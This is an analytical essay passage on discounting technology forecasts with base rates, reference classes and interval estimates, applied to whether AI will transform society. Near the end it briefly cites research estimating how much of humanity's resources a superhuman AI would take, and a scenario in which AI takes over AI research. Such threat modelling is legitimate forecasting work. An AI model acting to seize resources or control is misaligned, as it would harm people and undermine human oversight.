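A scorer at year 20 could try to correct for this. If only a fifth of eventual transformations happen within 20 years, dividing 1% by one-fifth gives the right answer, 5%. But the correction also magnifies the effect of luck. If two transformations had happened early instead of one, the estimate would be 10%, and if none had, it would be zero. The scorer would also need to know how long transformations usually take, and most of what we know about that comes from a few famous successes.

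This lag matters less for older lists. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are nearly sixty years old, so most of the slow successes among them should be visible by now. Technology Review's first picks have had half as long as electric motors needed, and its later ones much less. The 101 medical promises fall in between. One had led to a widely used treatment after about twenty years, and at least two had after about thirty.

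A long lag can explain why a technology hasn't yet transformed society only if the technology already works. Kahn and Wiener predicted human hibernation, but nobody can do it, so its lack of effect isn't due to hospitals being slow to reorganize.

### Slow or dead?

Supporters of a technology that has disappointed can always say that it is only late, as electricity was. Because this defense sets no deadline, continued failure cannot refute it. David was careful not to use the example of electricity this way. He wrote that it might have been too soon in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but that this was "not at all the same thing" as predicting a surge in productivity.

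The defense that a technology "is only late" is weak by itself. In the imaginary list of a hundred technologies, 99 have not transformed society at year 20, and only four of those ever will. If we know nothing else about one of the 99, the defense has about a 4% chance of being right. People remember electricity because it was one of the few late technologies that did transform society.

A fall in productivity is also weak evidence that a technology will eventually succeed, despite the J-curve. In the example above, measured productivity would drop to 0.90 even if the new procedures turned out to be worthless, so at that stage a slow success looks the same as a waste of money.

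Other evidence can help separate the late successes from the failures. Suppose all four late successes have steadily rising use at year 20, as do 16 of the 95 technologies that never transform anything. Among the 20 technologies with rising use, the chance of success is then 20%, up from 4% for the whole group, though most still fail.

Rising use is probably the best single sign that a technology will change society even if its effects have yet to appear. Electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled between 1899 and 1904 and more than doubled again by 1909, though they had barely affected productivity by then. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, use of the Picturephone fell.

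Falling costs help too, but they can come late. Someone in 1902 would have seen electricity getting cheaper by only 1.3% a year and might have dismissed it just before prices began to drop quickly. The cost also has to matter to buyers. Cheaper power alone would have done little for most factories, because power was a small part of their expenses.

Complementary investment, or money spent to make a new technology useful, is most convincing as evidence of the technology's promise when it comes from users. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power from a central steam engine. A few years later, lathe makers were redesigning their products for electric power. These firms were risking their own money on electricity, whereas AT&T's spending on the Picturephone showed only that the seller believed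 in it. Users can be wrong too, and David warns that some of the money spent during these transitions goes to approaches that fail.

The results of the earliest adopters also matter. Some factories reported much higher output by 1901, two decades before the national figures rose. If the companies best placed to use a technology have gained nothing after having it for years, there is little reason to expect others to benefit.

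Finally, an excuse for delay is believable only if the obstacle is getting smaller. Old factories wear out, and utilities can build more power stations. But Japanese experts kept postponing the date by which they expected a way to stop cancer from spreading. The goal may still be achievable, but nothing in their forecasts suggests that it was getting closer.

These signs can mislead in both directions. Laser use rose and costs fell, but economists still disagree about whether lasers transformed anything. Video calling would have failed nearly every test in 1974. The Picturephone did fail as a product, but video calling became common decades later.

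Asking for a number and a date is the simplest protection against endless excuses. In 1904, when electric motors supplied 11% of factory power, a believer could have predicted 20% by 1909 and been right by a comfortable margin. AT&T gave both a number and a date for the Picturephone and missed by a wide margin.

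## From a success rate to a discount

Readers can correct a forecast's number and date by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. The discount is the size of the correction. If a forecaster gives a new device an 80% chance of changing how people live, a reader who lowers this to 10% because similar claims usually failed has applied a large discount.

### Multiplying the stages

A technology's chance of transforming society is the product of three rates:

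*chance of arrival × chance of wide use, given arrival × chance of transformation, given wide use*

On the made-up magazine list from 1970, the three rates were 7/10, 4/7 and 1/4. Multiplying them gives 1/10, which matches a direct count of one transformation out of ten technologies. The formula also shows at which stage the others failed.

It only works if all three rates describe the same technologies. Take two more invented lists of a hundred items each, one cautious and one bold:

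| | Cautious list | Bold list |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Came into wide use | 40 of those 80 (50%) | 8 of those 10 (80%) |
| Transformed society | 2 of those 40 (5%) | 4 of those 8 (50%) |
| **Share of the whole list** | **2%** | **4%** |

Combining the cautious list's arrival rate with the bold list's other two rates gives 32%, and the opposite combination gives 0.25%. Neither figure is close to what happened on either list.

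Multiplying Kahn and Wiener's 45% by the 50% of Technology Review's 2001 picks that came into wide use would make the same mistake with the real lists. That 50% is a share of all ten picks, so it already accounts for any that never arrived. And some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, such as pervasive business use of computers, already required wide use.

People who guess the rates for a new technology can also go wrong by ignoring how passing one stage affects the chance of passing the next. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Whatever had helped Trump pass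 the first four stages was likely to help him pass the rest. Similarly, the falling costs that make a device practical may also help it spread.

The same mistake affected the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two babies had died. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes how a pediatrician squared the chance of one crib death, about 1 in 8,500, and told the court that the chance of two in one family was 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths seem to run in families, so a second is more likely after a first.

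Yudkowsky has two further objections. A technology may skip a stage, as nuclear weapons did when they changed international politics without wide use. People also tend to avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a skeptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Eight stages at 75% each, for example, give an overall probability of 10%.

These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't make multiplication a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, replied that its top forecasters used this method all the time. Rates counted from a single old list also avoid the first problem, because the scorer looks only at technologies that passed the earlier stage.

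### Probability, size and date

A forecast can overstate the probability of an effect, overstate its size or date it too early, and each error needs its own discount. Say a company claims that its home battery has an 80% chance of cutting the average power bill by 40% within ten years. A skeptical reader might lower the probability to 30% and the saving to 15%, and extend the period to twenty years. The expected saving then drops from 32% of the bill (80% of 40%) to 4.5% (30% of 15%).

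The probability and date discounts overlap. In Mullins's 2018 study, 57% of the forecast events had happened, but only 35% had happened on time. A reader could start with a 35% chance of success around the forecast date, or a 57% chance of success at a later date. Using both the 35% chance and a later date would count lateness twice.

There is less evidence on market size. Jeffrey Funk found market data for 33 of Technology Review's 40 early picks, according to *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Fourteen had sales of less than $100 million and eight had between $100 million and $1 billion, so the median pick was in the second group. Data mining had more than $100 billion. The four largest markets must have made up at least 70% of the total.

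The right discount for size therefore depends on the question. Someone asking what a typical pick will achieve should expect a small market, even if the pick makes some sales. An investor who backs all forty cares about the average, which depends mostly on a few very large successes.

Forecast dates need a wider range as well as a later midpoint. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends broad confidence intervals for the timing of innovations, which makes sense because many forecasts were decades too early or too late.

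### Four successes in forty

Those four large markets give a success rate of 10%, but another forty picks by similar editors might easily have produced two or seven. The textbook formula for a 95% range is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. Here it gives 0.7% to 19.3%.

That formula is unreliable for small samples. A 95% range should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated how often the textbook range does so when the true rate is one-half, and got 95.1% with 17 cases, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. For small samples, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), their paper, recommends either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. With *x* successes and *z* = 1.96, its two parts are:

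- **Center:** (*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²)
- **Distance to either end:** *z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

For 4 successes in 40, the center is 13.5% and the distance is 9.5 points, so the range is 4% to 23%. The earlier range of 3% to 24% comes from a slightly more cautious method.

Leaving out the seven picks without market data would raise the rate to 4 in 33, or 12%. But most of the seven were broad sets of techniques, such as "enviromatics", so they probably weren't large markets that Funk overlooked.

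A bigger problem is that both formulas treat the picks as independent, when several may depend on the same advance. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from the same clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) explains that ignoring such clusters usually makes the range too narrow. If everyone in a cluster were identical, measuring a second person would add no information.

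The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than items in different clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The table shows how the Wilson interval changes if the forty picks form ten families of four.

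| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent picks | 95% range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 4% to 23% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 25 | 3% to 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 2% to 33% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 10 | 2% to 40% |

*Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives a simpler formula that widens the textbook range instead. With ρ at 0.5, the formula would put the lower end at about −5%, which is impossible.

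Nobody seems to have measured ρ for technologies. In studies of people it is mostly below 0.2, and Littenberg and MacLean's median was about 0.02. The gap between computing and the other fields on Kahn and Wiener's list implies a value of roughly 0.05 to 0.17, depending on how many of the hundred items were about computing. Technologies in a narrow family should be more alike than that, so 0.2 to 0.5 seems a reasonable guess. The long-run rate could then be from 2% or 3% to about 30%. This range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and a different definition of success would shift the whole range.

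### Correcting an overconfident forecaster

Kahn and Wiener's confidence was 90% to 95%, but their success rate was about 45%. One way to turn that gap into a correction is to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The middle of their range, 92.5%, is odds of about 12 to 1, and a success rate of 45% is odds of about 0.8 to 1. Their odds were therefore too high by a factor of about 15.

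To correct an 80% forecast from a similar forecaster, we convert it to odds of 4 to 1, divide by 15 to get 0.27 to 1, and convert back to a probability of 21%. Dividing the odds works better here than subtracting 47.5 percentage points from every forecast, which would make a 40% forecast negative.

The factor of 15 is much less certain than it looks. It assumes the strongest reading of Kahn and Wiener's words. If they expected only 60 successes, the factor is about 2, and if they expected 95, it is 23. Accepting Hines's near misses would also raise the success rate to 74% and lower the factor to about 4. For comparison, the factor is only 2 to 4 for the people in Muehlhauser's example, who were right 70% to 80% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence.

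The field also makes a large difference. About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts succeeded, so if Kahn and Wiener were equally confident in every field, their factor was about 3 for computing and 18 to 25 for the rest. Using a factor of 15 for every field would discount a computing forecast too much and most others too little.

We can reasonably use the same factor for a forecaster who also claims that a new technology will arrive within a few decades, is about as confident, and hasn't corrected for past failures. Predictions about a technology's effects probably need a larger factor, given Wise's results. If the forecaster has a long record of comparable forecasts, that record is a better guide. For example, Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 bets, so it would be wrong to divide his odds by 15.

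The correction is also doubtful for probabilities far from 92.5%. Kahn and Wiener's second list had 25 possibilities to which they gave roughly even odds. Dividing even odds by 15 gives a probability of about 6%, or one or two successes in 25. Scoring that list would show whether they were equally overconfident about technologies they considered less likely.

The factor also can't apply to every statement a forecaster makes. Someone who gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving also gives it a 50% chance of not arriving. Applying the factor to the first statement lowers the chance of arrival to 6%, while applying it to the second raises the chance of arrival to 94%. Because the factor corrects excessive optimism about new technology, it should apply only to the stated chance of arrival.

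### What heralding adds

Even if only 10% of heralded technologies succeed, heralding may be strong evidence in their favor. It depends on how often other technologies succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

*odds of success for a heralded technology = odds of success for any technology × (share of successes that were heralded ÷ share of failures that were heralded)*

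The ratio in brackets shows how much heralding tells us. If it equals 1, the heralds do no better than someone picking at random.

Funk's figures supply part of the calculation. Four of the magazine's picks passed $10 billion. He also listed eight technologies that passed it by 2015 but that the magazine had not picked, including tablet computers, social networking and wearable computing. So the magazine had picked 4 of the 12 successes, or a third. It had also picked 36 failures, if the seven picks without data count as failures.

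What we don't know is how many technologies the editors could have picked but didn't, and that number decides the answer:

| Other technologies available | Success rate among them | Success rate among all technologies | Ratio in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 4% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9.5 |

The success rate for heralded technologies is 10% in every row. If there were 80 alternatives, a listed technology was no more likely to succeed than an unlisted one. If there were 1,000, the editors were very good at spotting winners, even though nine out of ten of their picks failed. The true number of alternatives was probably well above 80, because universities and companies had so many research projects under way, but it depends on what counts as a separate technology.

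Funk calls his survey of the missed technologies "nonsystematic", so the magazine may have missed more than eight, which would make heralding less informative. Removing data mining and biometrics, which were already in fairly wide use when the magazine picked them, would also make it less informative. The magazine would then have 2 successes in 38 picks, and its list would be uninformative if there were only 152 other candidates.

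When several magazines name the same technology, we can't multiply by a separate ratio for each one, because their editors read the same research and one another. The same calculation applies to ridicule. *Not even wrong* points out that people dismissed aircraft, telephones and personal computers as toys, but also dismissed plenty of things that never became more than toys. If successes and failures are equally likely to be mocked, the ratio is 1 and mockery doesn't change the odds of success.

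### After a technology passes a stage

Once a finding passes a stage, that stage drops out of the formula. Among the 101 medical promises, one had led to a widely used treatment by 2002, so the starting chance was about 1%. The table shows how the chance rises as a finding passes each stage, and how much we would have to correct the estimate of an enthusiast who always claims 80%.

| Stage already passed | Chance of wide use | Divide the enthusiast's odds by |
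|---|---|---|
| Promise in a leading journal | 1 in 101 (1%) | 400 |
| A randomized trial | 1 in 27 (4%) | 104 |
| A favorable trial | 1 in 19 (5%) | 72 |
| Licensed use | 1 in 5 (20%) | 16 |

Passing each step raises a finding's chance of success by a factor of one over the share of findings that passed it. Only 27% of findings reached a trial, so reaching one made success almost four times as likely. A favorable result added much less, because most of the tested findings had one. The percentages are very rough because they rest on a single success, but it is clearly wrong to cite the 1% against a drug that doctors can already prescribe.

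A technology that passes a stage sooner than expected may deserve more than this automatic increase. Yudkowsky argues that people revise their views less when they imagine an unlikely success than when they see it happen. The technology may have been better than the others on its list all along, in which case the others' success rates at later stages would understate its chances. But a device's spread is weaker evidence of this if a government gave it away than if people paid for it.

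The three discounts shrink at different times. Once a technology arrives, wide use and transformation become more likely, but its arrival is little evidence of how large the effect will be. Even wide use doesn't settle the size of the effect, as the fingerprint sensor shows. The date discount shrinks when the remaining work is visible, as when most factories have electric motors but haven't yet rearranged their machines.

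### Counting the base rate twice

Some forecasters have already allowed for past failures. Suppose an engineer first guesses that a technology has a 75% chance of arriving but, knowing that such guesses are usually too high, publishes 30%. A reader can accept the 30%, or replace the engineer's correction by applying Kahn and Wiener's factor to the first guess, which gives 17%. Applying the factor to the published 30% would count the same failures twice and give 3%.

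It is often hard to tell whether a forecaster has done this. The simplest check is to ask for the estimate before and after any correction. If that isn't possible, we can compare the forecaster's earlier published estimates with what happened, since those estimates would reflect any habitual correction.

A single reader can also double count, by starting from a 10% success rate and then lowering it because the new device is expensive and unfinished. Most technologies on the old lists were also expensive and unfinished when they were heralded, so the 10% already reflects this. Changing the rate makes sense only if something sets the device apart from the rest of its class, such as a price far above theirs at the same stage.

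Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* criticizes a looser version of this, in which people move an estimate away from a suspected bias by an amount they choose by intuition. They may call this using base rates even though they haven't counted any cases. The essay accepts that the adjustment can be reasonable, provided people describe it as an intuitive correction for bias.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader worries much more about overconfidence based on oversimplified models than about underconfidence. Another says Yudkowsky reads the research as showing that people warned about overconfidence often can't tell whether they have corrected too little or too much. The lists suggest that overconfidence is the more common problem in technology forecasts, but most of the forecasts on them came from people who wanted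 to announce something.

### Choosing the class to suit the answer

Anyone who wants a particular discount can usually find a reference class that gives it. A maker of computerized glasses could cite the 80% success rate of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts, while a critic could cite Kurzweil's predictions about wearable computers. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* calls such arguments "reference class tennis". In its example, one person compares the internet to the invention of agriculture, another compares it to television, and past cases can't settle which comparison is right.

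In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that probability is always relative to some condition, so nothing has a true probability apart from any class. On this view, the glasses can have one chance of success as a computing product and another as something people wear. He concedes that this leaves open which number to rely on when making a decision.

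In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised looking at the statistics for several reference classes. If they agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought.

When a narrow class and a broad one have different success rates, we can combine them. Say two of three earlier products very like the glasses succeeded, compared with 10% of heralded technologies in general. One method adds imaginary cases from the broad class to the three real ones. The number to add is 1/ρ − 1, where ρ again measures how alike the members of a narrow class are. The more alike they are, the fewer cases we add, and the more the three real ones count. If ρ is 0.2, we add four cases with 0.4 successes, for a total of 2.4 successes in 7, or 34%. If ρ is 0.05, we add 19 cases with 1.9 successes, and the estimate falls to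 18%.

This calculation is only as fair as the choice of the three products. Someone who remembers two famous successes and then looks for a category that contains them will get a high number whatever the value of ρ. It is better to define the class before checking how its members turned out, and to publish the results for every class considered. It also helps to apply the same definition to a technology one hopes will fail. For example, if the glasses are classed with computers because they contain a chip, a rival's refrigerator that contains a chip must be classed with them too.

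## Whether AI belongs with earlier heralded technologies

The case for discounting claims about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most heralded technologies did not transform society.
2. AI is a heralded technology.
3. Nothing we know about AI sets it apart enough to expect a different outcome.
4. Therefore, claims that AI will transform society deserve low credence.

This reasoning works only if "transform society" means the same thing throughout. Electricity transformed society as a general-purpose technology, but the agricultural revolution was a larger change. Some prominent skeptics expect AI to matter about as much as electricity and doubt only that it will change society as much as farming did.

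### Most heralded technologies did not transform society

The old lists support this well. Only about 1% to 3% of heralded technologies became general-purpose technologies, counting each transformation once.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, reached a similar figure from a timeline of historic inventions. He estimated that an invention on the timeline had a 1.3% chance of transforming the world within fifty years, using this formula:

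*(transformations + ½) ÷ (inventions + 1)*

Adding 0.5 to the number of transformations and 1 to the number of inventions keeps a small sample from giving an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. For example, two transformations among twenty inventions give 2.5 ÷ 21, or 12%, instead of 10%.

The best objection, from the same document, is that nobody expected most of the inventions on the timeline to change the world. When Freitas-Groff kept only those that could plausibly have seemed world-changing in advance, the estimate rose to 17.8%. AI clearly belongs in this narrower group.

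But 17.8% is probably too high for heralded technologies in general. A timeline of inventions omits promised technologies that nobody invented, such as human hibernation. Knowing what happened next also makes it hard to judge how promising the telephone looked in 1876, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his definitions are subjective. His ten-year estimate for the same group is 19.5%, higher than the fifty-year one. That can't be right for a single set of inventions, because anything that transforms the world within ten years also does so within fifty.

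The sample is also small, and he calculates that the fifty-year rate could be as high as 54%. His weighted average of the two estimates is 13.7%, which implies that he gave the narrower group three times as much weight.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer supports the premise with several examples, chiefly the Human Genome Project. Very smart people expected it to change human life forever, and he calls the results "notoriously underwhelming". But in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, he also expects genome editing to fundamentally transform many parts of life within a hundred years. If he is right, the genome project may be a better example of a long lag than of a failure.

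### Should we assume that we live in ordinary times?

DeBoer makes another argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, which doesn't require counting technologies. If humanity lasts 300,000 years in all, a hundred-year life covers so little of that time that it is unlikely to include the most important period. People also tend to overrate the importance of their own time, so he wants extraordinary evidence before believing that ours is special.

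He puts one lifetime at 0.33% of human history. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, points out that the correct figure is 0.033%, but his main objection is that great events don't all occur at a steady rate per year:

| Events occur at a steady rate per | Example | Share of past events expected in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Asteroid strikes | 0.03% |
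| Person born | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Unit of technological and economic progress | The most important invention | 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today. The 15% is Alexander's best guess, based on how much of the proportional growth in productivity has happened since deBoer's birth. Since there have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles the 15% to get about a 30% chance that another such change comes in a lifetime.

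Alexander is right that a new invention is more likely in a century full of laboratories than in the Stone Age. But he calculates his rate from only two revolutions, which is very few. The usual 95% range for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which would put the chance anywhere from 4% to 66%. The method also assumes that revolutions occur in proportion to growth, even though the Industrial Revolution caused much of the growth that Alexander measures. The 30% figure covers a revolution caused by any technology, so the chance for AI alone must be lower.

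DeBoer replied that progress has slowed since about 1970. An American brought forward from 1910 to 1960 would have been astonished by the plumbing, electric light, cars and telephones in ordinary homes, while someone brought forward from 1960 to 2010 would mostly have seen better versions of familiar things. The share of babies who died in their first year fell from about 15% to 2.6% between 1910 and 1960, and to 0.6% by 2010.

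This is good evidence against assuming that progress always accelerates, but it doesn't justify going back to 0.03%. Alexander had already allowed for the slowdown, which lowered his figure from 20% to 15%.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says a similar argument is close to what once made him most hesitant. He considers an even larger claim, that this century could determine whether a stable civilization spreads across the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that such a civilization begins within the next hundred centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Karnofsky puts the chance for this century at 15% to 30%, and he accepts that he has to justify the difference.

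### AI is a heralded technology

Hardly anyone denies this, and some forecasts about AI have failed badly. Helmer's panel, for example, expected a high-IQ machine by 1990. Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, cite a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars made by industry insiders since 1960. By 2023, 27 of the predictions had a known outcome, and all 27 were wrong.

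That result is less damning than it looks. Elon Musk made eight of the 31 predictions, so they are not independent tests. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so it is more accurate to describe the technology as late than to say it never arrived.

Karnofsky disputes the common claim that experts have been announcing human-level AI as "just around the corner" since the field began. He relies on an Open Philanthropy review of the history and discloses that he ran the organization at the time. The review found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks.

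If this history is right, skeptics who list many failed waves of AI forecasts are partly counting one bad period several times and partly counting forecasts about something else. The early forecasters were still wrong, but their mistakes are weaker evidence about later forecasters, many of whom had learned from those mistakes.

#### How much do decades of failure count?

Another Open Philanthropy report used as little information about AI as possible to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It considered how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

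Laplace's rule is the simplest calculation of this kind. After *N* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

*m ÷ (N + m + 1)*

By 2021, researchers had failed for 65 years, counting from 1956. The rule gives a 15 ÷ 81, or about 19%, chance of success by 2036. After a thousand years of failure, it would give only a 1.5% chance. A few decades without success are therefore weak evidence that a goal is out of reach.

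Laplace's rule gives too high a probability here, because it assigns even odds of success in the first year. The report used more cautious versions and also considered other measures of effort. The table compares its best guesses with Karnofsky's 2021 estimates, which are for AI that can automate essentially all the human work that drives scientific progress.

| By | Report's best guess | Karnofsky's estimate | Factor by which his odds are higher |
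|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky says he doesn't face an enormous burden of proof because the report's numbers are not much lower than his. That is fair for 2036, but for the later dates he needs evidence about AI that multiplies the odds by seven or eight, which is a moderate burden.

These percentages also give the chance that the technology will arrive. They can't be compared directly with the 1% to 3% of heralded technologies that became general-purpose technologies, because most of the others either never arrived or had limited effects. Karnofsky treats arrival and transformation as nearly the same event because he thinks a machine able to do all scientific work would change the world soon afterward. Most skeptics dispute that arrival would lead to transformation so directly.

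"AI" can also mean the systems people already use or a future system that can do everything a scientist does. The possibility that a technology might never arrive should lower the probability of it transforming society only for the future system.

### Nothing we know about AI sets it apart enough

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known defense of grouping AI with earlier technologies. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent, and they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion. A better model can appear in months, but someone still has to build the tool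 and persuade firms to adopt it.

According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. One reason is safety. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often failed in real use. Another is that AI has trouble learning to handle unusual situations. A self-driving car can drive for thousands of hours on ordinary roads without learning what to do when a box falls off the truck in front.

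These obstacles are greatest where mistakes can kill people. A programmer can try a new tool the day it comes out and discard a bad result, so some large parts of the economy may change much faster than hospitals.

Slow diffusion delays a transformation but has little bearing on whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies too. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet, all of which are among the 24 general-purpose technologies that Bekar and colleagues counted. Their essay is therefore a reason to expect any transformation much later than forecast, but not a reason to think AI is unlikely to transform society.

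The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much more than timing. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years, and it answered them in the essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay by a different writer, revisits some of the same points with another year of evidence.

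Whether AI resembles earlier heralded technologies depends partly on whether it can improve quickly without first spreading through the economy. If a few AI companies can automate their own research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't hold the technology back much. Narayanan and Kapoor think reaching AGI will itself require much more innovation and adoption, because AI has to learn from real-world use.

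#### Bottlenecks

Ramani and Wang argue that even very capable AI would have a limited effect on growth if it left some essential work unchanged. They imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings, where AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction. Articles can't replace buildings, so the economy might only double in size.

We can reproduce their result by assuming that people want articles and buildings in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share *s* of all work *k* times faster, output grows by a factor of:

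*1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)*

In the table, *k* is 100. The last column spreads the gain over 25 years and leaves out all other sources of growth.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output multiplied by | Average growth from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.9% a year |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8% a year |
| 80% | 5 | 6.5% a year |
| 90% | 9 | 9.3% a year |
| 100% | 100 | 20.2% a year |

Ramani and Wang are right that automating most work is very different from automating all of it. If a tenth of the work is left over, the economy grows nine-fold instead of a hundred-fold. But growth seems likely to stay ordinary only in the cases near the top of the table. They note that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never passed 3% a year, and speeding up half of all work would by itself bring growth close to that rate. Assuming fixed proportions is also pessimistic, since people can usually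 buy more of whatever has become cheap.

Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt explosive growth, but a weak reason to doubt that AI could matter as much as electricity. Ramani and Wang seem to agree, since they say that AI ending up like the steam engine would be an important and exciting outcome.

They apply the same reasoning to research. If AI summarizes papers instantly but people still have to move liquids between test tubes, the manual work limits how fast research can go. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who thinks partial automation of invention may bring "no acceleration at all" because every essential step has to get faster.

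Their evidence that AI would fail to overcome technical obstacles has held up poorly. In 2023 they quoted an analysis that called hundreds of billions of dollars of further hardware spending "not practical", but a year later big technology companies were investing at about that rate. Their argument about social obstacles has held up better. London still employs train drivers, for example, although the technology to replace some of them has existed for decades.

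Karnofsky considers the steady growth of the last two centuries a reasonable ground for skepticism about transformative AI, especially before 2036. He replies that growth accelerated over most of earlier history. One Open Philanthropy model that extends the whole trend predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warns against relying heavily on that projection, which depends on treating two centuries of fairly steady growth as a temporary pause.

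#### Four claimed differences

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 guide for policymakers, answers people who compare AI to virtual reality, the metaverse and digital collectibles. It gives four reasons why AI is different:

- AI produces cognitive work, whereas most earlier technologies added to physical strength or access to information.
- AI can help build better AI.
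- People can adapt one model to many tasks, often just by changing the instructions.
- AI reaches users through phones, computers and networks that they already have.

These are good reasons not to group AI with the metaverse, but less convincing reasons to set it apart from computers or electricity. Adaptability is part of what makes something a general-purpose technology, and computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades.

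Existing networks remove one cause of delay. Electricity needed new wiring in every building, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months over connections people already had. But factory owners also had to reorganize their work around electric motors, and downloading an app doesn't make that kind of change for a company. The Centre for Future Generations itself expects physical work to change more slowly.

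AI's role in its own development is the most important of the four, because it could make progress much faster than in any earlier case. If AI doubles the speed of half the work in AI research, the formula for bottlenecks implies that the whole process runs only a third faster. If AI could do nearly all of the work, past technologies would be a poor guide to what happens next. The premise that nothing sets AI apart is therefore weakest on this point, and whether it fails depends on how much of the research AI can do.

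### How the answer changes with the class

Each row of the table puts AI in a different reference class.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All heralded technologies | Became a general-purpose technology | 1% to 3% |
| Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts | Came true | About 80% |
| The same forecasts | Produced a separate general-purpose technology | 4% to 10% |
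| Inventions that seemed potentially transformative | Transformed the world within fifty years | 18% |
| General-purpose technologies | Brought about an agricultural or industrial revolution | 4% to 8% |

An optimist who cites 80% and a skeptic who cites 1% disagree mostly about which outcome to count. If both count how often a forecast led to a separate general-purpose technology, comparing AI with computing rather than with all heralded technologies raises the rate from 1–3% to 4–10%. The higher range rests on a single case, because it counts the whole digital transformation as one success among the 10 to 25 computing forecasts.

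Classing AI as a general-purpose technology assumes that it will transform society, because economists give that label only to technologies that have already succeeded or look certain to. The class is still useful for estimating how large AI's effects will be, if one accepts that AI belongs in it. Of the 24 technologies on Bekar and colleagues' list, only the domestication of plants and the steam engine are obvious candidates for having started a revolution, and the role of steam is doubtful. That gives one or two in 24, the 4% to 8% in the table.

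The argument for discounting predictions about AI is therefore strong against the claim that AI will bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, unless AI's role in research sets it apart. The argument is much weaker against the claim that AI will be another general-purpose technology. Heralded technologies are too broad a class for that comparison, since many of them never worked, and several leading skeptics already group AI with electricity.

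#### Freitas-Groff's wider set

Freitas-Groff also looked well beyond technology, because he wanted to estimate how much of humanity's resources a superhuman AI would come to control. These are his averages for fifty years:

| Reference class | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New species more intelligent than the rest | Share of resources they take | 6% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 20% |
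| AI systems so far | Share of the economy they would automate if trends continued | 31% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance of transforming the world | 14% |

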